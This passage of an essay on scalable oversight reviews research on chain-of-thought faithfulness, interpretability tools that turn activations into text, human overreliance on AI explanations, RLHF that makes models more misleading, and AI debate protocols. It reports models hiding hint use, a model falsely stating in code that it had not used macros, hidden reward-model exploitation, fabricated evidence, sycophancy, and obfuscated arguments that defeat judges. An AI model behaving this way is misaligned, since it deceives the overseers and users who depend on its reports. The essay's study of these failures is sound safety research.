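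The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. Models failed to mention social pressure more often than they failed to mention cheating. This is somewhat reassuring if the main worry is cheating, but less so for a patient whose AI doctor is swayed by what the patient already believes.

Some switches were probably due to chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If chance produced that many for every hint, the acknowledgement rate for the earlier-conversation hint would really be about 50%, still the lowest in the table.

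The rates also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of AI judges. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Nearly all the models' reasoning mentioned the professor, but much of it didn't say that the professor's opinion was why the answer had changed. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) therefore uses a grader that separates reasoning that uses a cue from reasoning that only notices it. This seems the right distinction, since a model could write that it was ignoring the professor and still switch to the professor's answer.

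Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, models that were influenced by a hint mentioned it in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the hint in their answers, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

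Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 was given hints while solving logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. When it didn't acknowledge a helpful hint, someone reading its reasoning would have thought it had solved the puzzle by itself.

Hints in the question are easy to notice, but an AI that reads a user's emails or browses the web can be influenced by anything it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 downloadable models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Either the user's message or a document fetched by a software tool also revealed which side the user would favour. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to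 infer the user's view. The researchers then checked the reasoning for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came through the tool than through the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's view, although the 11 models tested on this could identify it from the raw material more than 80% of the time. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning never changed the difference between message and tool by more than 7 points. Depending on the condition, 43–58% of answers matched the user's view. Each question had two sides, so some answers probably matched by chance, and in those cases the model had no decision to report. Chance matches would make the models look less faithful than they are, but they probably don't explain why every model stated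 the decision less often with the tool.

Written reasoning can be useful even if it leaves things out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The reasoning should be most informative on long problems, where a model needs to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. The multiple-choice questions didn't require this, so a model could follow a hint without mentioning it.

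Newer models rely less on written reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also does some of its reasoning in a form that isn't natural language, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI researchers said the resulting alarm was unwarranted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that people will need other ways to check a model's alignment.

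### Turning internal activity into text

The main alternative is to look inside the network. As a language model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which hold information that may never appear in its writing. One way to read activations is to train a second model to answer questions about them, as *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a method that doesn't need a question. They train two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation and describes it in English. The second sees only this description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards both copies for making the recovered activation close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. They score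 the result as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the recovered one and *h̄* is the average of all activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions lose a fair amount.

This training doesn't reward a description for sounding right, so it avoids the main flaw in the diamond reporter's training. But before it, the first copy learns to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be "thinking" as it read a given text. This resembles a human simulator, with Claude in place of the human. The later training should correct a wrong guess only if the guess makes the activation harder to recover.

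The descriptions have revealed things that models did not write. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain this, but in the descriptions of its activations, the line appeared as a trick to mislead the grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew when it was taking a test. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions showed such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10, the model never mentioned it in writing. In a comparison set of 50 ordinary coding conversations, the descriptions showed awareness in two, both about designing tests.

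But the descriptions also contain many false statements. According to one, a passage about Korean history named a particular chronicle, but the passage didn't mention it. The general themes are right more often than the details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Activation oracles make mistakes too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that such answers come with no indication of certainty.

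Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its working models are now based on tools that translate activations into text. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also stopped making the full explanation of neural networks its main focus, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A full explanation would show directly which reasons produced an answer, but neither team now seems to expect one soon.

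### Checking the translation

A description could let the second copy recover an activation and still mislead people. For example, the two copies might develop a private code in which the choice of words carries information unrelated to their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The second copy recovered the activations almost as well from these versions, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

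People can check a description's account of the text the model was reading, but they can't directly check its account of what the model believed. They can instead change something that should affect the belief and compare the descriptions before and after. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 tests to make them more realistic. The descriptions then showed either the same amount of test awareness or less on every test, as they should if they reflect what the model believes. This doesn't show that the amounts are right. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

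A correct description of what an activation contains may still not give the model's reasons, because the model might not use that information in its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see how the model responds.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence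 that the planned rhyme influenced what the model wrote, though it also shows that the method is imprecise.

These checks help little with information that the tools fail to report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words. Models may also hold some information in a form they can't express in language, and a concept alien to humans would have no good English translation.

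Researchers can test for omissions by giving a model a secret and seeing whether the tools find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that had read an invented study describing 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents using the descriptions to investigate the model could discover what it was doing, even without access to its training data.

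This result depended on where in the network the researchers looked. Descriptions of activations from just before the midpoint mentioned the biased scoring systems and sometimes named the invented study. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the scoring systems that explained them. The researchers could tell that something was missing because they already knew about the scoring systems. An investigator who had only the descriptions from the later point might have concluded that the model simply had a bias toward chocolate, and missed the reason for it.

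## Do explanations help people catch a stronger adviser's errors?

Even if a tool could read an AI's real reasons for recommending a drug, a doctor would still have to decide whether to prescribe it. Most people who take advice from an AI have only its answer and whatever explanation comes with it, and no rival expert to point out mistakes. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow wrong advice from an AI. In most experiments, explanations haven't reduced overreliance, even though a bad reason should warn people that the answer may be bad too.

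### Advice with and without reasons

Early experiments seemed encouraging, because people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was far more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that only made people trust the AI more would have raised their scores, and people would have scored even higher by leaving the decision to the AI.

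Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

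People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate on all three tasks than either the AI or people working without it. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. An argument for the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT. It didn't do so on the book reviews, perhaps because people found the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

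Language models write much more fluent explanations than the systems of 2020, but the pattern has mostly held. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy didn't improve, because they also followed more of the wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did no better than the neutral one, so people seem to have some resistance to aggressive persuasion.

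*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The kind of explanation may matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates the model DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and each group had 25 people.

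| What people saw besides the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements. The full reasoning also led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, as the two-sided explanation.

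### When an explanation makes checking easier

To account for these results, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer raves about the special effects. Those words are positive, and they may be exactly what led the AI to its answer, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A reader would have to read the whole review to discover this, and the AI was supposed to make that unnecessary.

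Both explanations highlight a passage of text, but only the first contains enough information to settle the question. The second may mislead even if it is perfectly faithful. Fok and Weld therefore think faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, though they accept that it helps people debug a system or predict how it will behave elsewhere.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments in support of the theory. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and people and the AI together did better than either alone in only three. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence had been enough to do this without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known.

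A newer experiment suggests that it is hard to judge in advance whether people can check an explanation. Fok and Weld classed the LSAT arguments in Bansal's experiment as impossible to check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten LSAT questions, six of which GPT-5 had answered correctly. People who saw only GPT-5's answers got 48.5% of the questions right and corrected 27.5% of its errors. People who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, beating GPT-5's own 60%, and corrected 47.5% of its errors. With the explanations that experts had written for Bansal's experiment, people got only 55.5% right. Perhaps GPT-5 laid out enough of each argument for readers to test it against the question. Each group had only 20 people, but the advantage was large, and the experiment is probably the best recent evidence that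 an AI's explanations can help people catch its mistakes.

People also have to think that checking is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice just as often with an explanation as without one. On hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations helped more when they were easier to read, and people followed less wrong advice when a correct answer paid more. So some people accept bad advice because they have decided that checking it takes too much effort, not because they are gullible.

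This is good news for checking a superintelligence, since a checkable explanation saves more work on harder problems. But a small change to the question can make the explanation uncheckable. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and an AI that has to say which is nearest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. They predict that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. That would probably work with an honest AI, but a dishonest one could recommend an exit 40 steps away and draw a 55-step route to another that is only 35 steps away. Someone who counted the steps on every path would still have to solve the maze to discover the shorter route.

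Links to sources are a more everyday way to make answers easy to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine of them, feeling slightly surer than when they accepted correct answers. Counting a second round with more questioning, there were 11 cases in which people got the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had looked at its sources. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and realised only from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. In the larger experiment that followed, according to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on right and wrong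 answers alike, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

### An adviser who is always wrong

People who can't check an answer might at least learn which advisers to ignore. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. This setup is called a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be false.

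In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with them. If the adviser had been right on the first four questions, it persuaded 96% of the students who had started with the correct answer to abandon it. Even when it had been wrong on all four, 61% of students adopted its answer.

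When nobody told the students the correct answers, the adviser's record made no useful difference. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Goldman's novice could check the expert's prediction by waiting for the eclipse, but most people who ask an AI for advice about a career or a diet never get a clear result, or get it years later.

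Even students who noticed that the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. After a run of wrong answers, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A judge of a superintelligence would need to know which it was, because an honest adviser with a gap in its knowledge, unlike a deceptive one, is safe to consult on other subjects.

In most of these experiments the researchers also chose questions so that the AI would often be wrong, which makes trusting it look more foolish than it usually is. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is then sensible, even in the rare cases where it turns out to be wrong, but only if the AI isn't choosing which questions to get wrong.

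### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

Before their LSAT experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Each person answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was almost unchanged, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation.

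In later groups, people with a language model's explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 on the visual puzzles and 4.40 on the LSAT. They corrected 16% of the AI's errors on the puzzles and nearly half on the LSAT. How well people felt they understood the explanations was therefore a very poor guide to how many errors they were catching.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written those after the AI had answered, and for only 56.5% of the actual reasoning. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

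Psychologists knew about this kind of false confidence long before language models. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how some of them worked. Many people couldn't, and lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts and procedures, perhaps because people can quickly find out whether they know a fact, but rarely have to explain how a device works. A judge could use the same test on an AI's explanation by trying to reconstruct it from memory, but this would reveal only gaps in the judge's understanding, because a false explanation can be easy to reconstruct.

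Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that mostly restated the finding. Some explanations included a remark about the brain that explained nothing. Ordinary adults and students taking a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially the bad ones. The remark didn't make explanations more satisfying to neuroscience experts, but no human would be an expert in a subject that only a superintelligence had mastered.

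The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought about a question for long enough, and Nguyen argues that the feeling of clarity is one. When ideas fit together and explanations come easily, people stop looking. This habit is reasonable when nobody is trying to exploit it, but it lets anyone who can produce the feeling artificially end an inquiry early. Conspiracy theories create this feeling by connecting everything to a single plot, and bureaucracies create it by turning a complicated question into a single number.

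Nguyen recommends becoming suspicious of ideas that feel too clear, much as people learn to be wary of snacks engineered to be delicious. This is good advice, but correct explanations often feel clear too, so a judge who distrusted every clear explanation from a superintelligence would reject the best ones too.

### Training on human approval

Training may also reward explanations that seem clear but are wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people give high ratings to errors that convince them, this process can make the model's errors more convincing.

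Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that people missed more of a model's errors after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often.

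| Task | Rise in approval | Errors people accepted before training | Errors people accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that people wrote for them. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

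Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later attempt to reproduce part of this work, casts doubt on the story results. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain the models on the other two tasks, though they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

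The original figures are therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. They may be better evidence about training with a judge that can't tell what is true, because the shortened stories accidentally put the reward model in that position. People rating a superintelligence's answers might always have the same problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the experiment usually had no way to determine the right answer either, whereas a superintelligence often would.

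Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and note that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. People rating answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, so a model can get higher ratings by agreeing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies ways to detect and correct this bias in preference data and reward models.

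The most direct remedy is to reward models for correct answers instead of answers that people approve, though this requires somebody to know the correct answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

In philosophy, usually nobody knows the correct answer. Suppose a developer wants an AI to get better at ethics and asks professional philosophers to grade its arguments. The AI writes 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are sound. The philosophers do impressively well, approving 80% of the sound arguments and only 10% of the unsound ones. They would still approve 40 sound arguments and 95 unsound ones, so about 70% of the arguments rewarded in training would be unsound. The next round of arguments would have more of whatever made those 95 convincing. An AI trained this way could sincerely recommend mistaken moral principles,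 and people might adopt them permanently.

Philosophy hasn't collapsed into sophistry even though philosophers also write for their colleagues' approval, but the same may not hold for an AI. A philosopher gets perhaps a few hundred verdicts from referees in a career, while an AI could learn from millions. The philosopher's colleagues are also about as clever as the philosopher, and they can keep looking for a flaw for decades.

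Developers could try to train an AI to be persuasive only when it is right by giving it questions with known answers and penalising it whenever it convinces a judge of something false. The AI might become more honest in general, or it might still mislead people wherever the trainers couldn't catch it, like the reporter in the diamond example. To find out which had happened in ethics, the developers would need a way to recognise a sound ethical argument other than asking philosophers whether it convinced them.

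## Can a weaker judge learn the truth from two stronger advisers who disagree?

A philosopher who grades an AI's argument alone has to find its flaws herself, but a second AI, as capable as the first, might find them for her. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned Christiano's earlier idea of paying one expert to attack another's advice into a full proposal for training AI. The judge in such a debate is in much the same position as Goldman's novice with two experts, except that she sets the rules and decides what to reward the experts for.

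### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In a debate, two AIs see the same question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which gave more information that was true and useful. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debaters may agree, but in most experiments they must argue for opposite answers.

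A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second might answer that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because neither debater thinks they decide the matter.

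Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, and Bob knows there are 168. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. She asks Alice to split her total into primes up to 500 and primes above 500. The two counts have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob points out a wrong count, and Alice splits it in the same way. The table leaves out some of the later splits.

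| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 169 | 168 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 74 | 73 |
| 751 to 1,000 | 37 | 36 |
| 876 to 1,000 | 19 | 18 |
| 989 alone | 1 | 0 |

After at most ten divisions, the dispute is about a single number. Here Alice has to say that 989 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 23 × 43. Forty divisions would be enough for all the numbers up to a trillion. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had to reject a correct count at every stage and would have lost.

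The general result concerns PSPACE, the same large class of memory-limited problems that interactive proofs can check. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a quick final check *H* such that

$$\text{the answer to } q \text{ is yes} \iff \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

When the answer is yes, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge's check comes out in her favour whatever Bob says. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

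The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and want to win, and that the judge carries out the final check without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and list many ways real debates could fall short of it. For example, people may refuse to give up a prior belief, or a sound argument may need concepts the judge doesn't have. The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter before either of these problems did.

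### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that on harder questions, debaters often can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. When people argued for true and false answers to physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate.

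Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. Every step is essential, and exactly one is wrong, but she doesn't know which. Bob knows from his own reasoning that her conclusion is false, but he can't find the bad step either. He can honestly say only that each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the bad one. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has only a 2% chance of finding the flaw. If she starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound and all 20 steps pass, her confidence should rise to only 50.5%.

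An honest Alice with a sound 1,000-step argument could look the same to the judge. A dishonest Bob would say there must be an error somewhere, and the judge would again find no error in 20 checks.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a liar can produce flawed arguments without knowing where the flaws are. She picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right, but has about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. She argues for it, then repeats the process. If her answer is wrong and the chances are independent, the probability that ten such sub-claims are all true is less than one in a thousand. She can therefore be fairly sure that at least one is false, which helps her defend a false answer, but nobody can get her to reveal which one because she doesn't know.

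Factoring gives a clearer example. A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. A liar could claim that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value *X* and none above it. An honest opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but they saw no similar way to recognise the bad physics arguments.

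They had fixed several other problems along the way. One dishonest tactic was to make a vague statement early on and choose its meaning later, depending on how the debate had gone. They countered this by keeping a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which wouldn't know what had come up since. This method works only with AI debaters, which are easy to copy. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, and concluded that judges could trust only arguments that were either short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

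### Arguments that can survive a few errors

A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the entire argument, which gives up most of the benefit of narrowing it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but only requires Bob to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than to find the flaw.

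1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks a yes is.
2. Alice breaks her answer into a few sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They then break up that sub-claim in the same way.
4. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim that remains.

Alice gains if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains more the further off he is. In the earlier rounds, she gains in the same way if Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with his probabilities for its parts.

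Against the obfuscated argument, Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true while still maintaining that the conclusion is false. Alice has to point to a step where he is badly wrong. She doesn't know where the flaw is, so she will almost always pick a true step, where he is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. (In practice Alice would have to group the steps into several levels with only a few sub-claims each, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number he considers at once.)

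An honest Alice with a sound argument of this kind would gain just as little. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

For a chain of 1,000 essential steps, *ρ* is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. When a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, *ρ* is only 4.

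The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim that might come up. If she can, and her argument is stable, she can beat any Bob. If she is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can beat her on average, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol thus errs towards rejecting true claims. Three of the present authors found an error in the original theorem's definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

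Those three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice gives her sub-claims and her answers to them. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one sub-claim at random for further debate.

Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical method is acceptable if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the method, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66, just over a quarter, must be bad. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because checking ten of the 66 at random would expose her about 95% of the time. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check them all. The protocol therefore doesn't let her rely on such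 a narrow majority.

If each paper's soundness depends on further sub-claims, the chance of catching a lie shrinks at every level. With a sensitivity limit *ρ* and *d* levels, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

With a limit of 4 and three levels, the chance that one debate exposes a lie is 1 in 64, so 191 debates would be enough to expose it 95% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

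This protocol's guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and an honest debater doesn't have to adapt to the opponent's strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters can learn about the judge's opinions only by asking. Interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the exact formula behind a check, but nobody has a formula for human judgement. A judge therefore can't check a 1,000-step argument in which every step matters without examining practically all of it. Mathematicians can use the proof checker Lean to verify such an argument, but a plan to cool the planet could also fail because of one wrong step and have no formal version to check.

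Both protocols also assume that everyone already agrees on how to combine the sub-claims. For example, the ten alignment papers that all relied on one theory might pass every check, because the mistake was in how the reader combined them.

### Two objections to winning honestly

A debater can tell the truth, win, and still influence the judge in ways she didn't ask for. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win a debate, so a debater can choose which true things to say, how to frame them and in what order. For example, an AI might correctly argue to a doctor that a drug works, but take all its evidence from trials by its owner's company. The doctor would reach the right verdict on the drug but think too highly of the company, and an opponent that cares only about the verdict would have no reason to object.

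Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can challenge any that are too far off. If the rules tolerate small errors, Alice can report 71% instead of 70% each time without lowering her chance of winning. Each report reveals very little, but the total information she conveys about some unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having Bob look for errors that keep going in the same direction, which limits the trick but gives the judge more work. Their mathematics measures only how much information the judge receives, not how far people's opinions would shift. I find the drug example more worrying than any leaked probability, and their remedy wouldn't catch it.

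Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question what kind of advantage a superintelligence would have. The PSPACE theorem assumes a debater with unlimited computing power. But computer scientists generally expect that no physical machine, however intelligent, can efficiently solve the hardest cases of the problems the theorem covers. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, probably does so well because it has learned regularities in the proteins found in nature. A superintelligence's advantage over people may likewise consist largely of knowing facts that people haven't learned.

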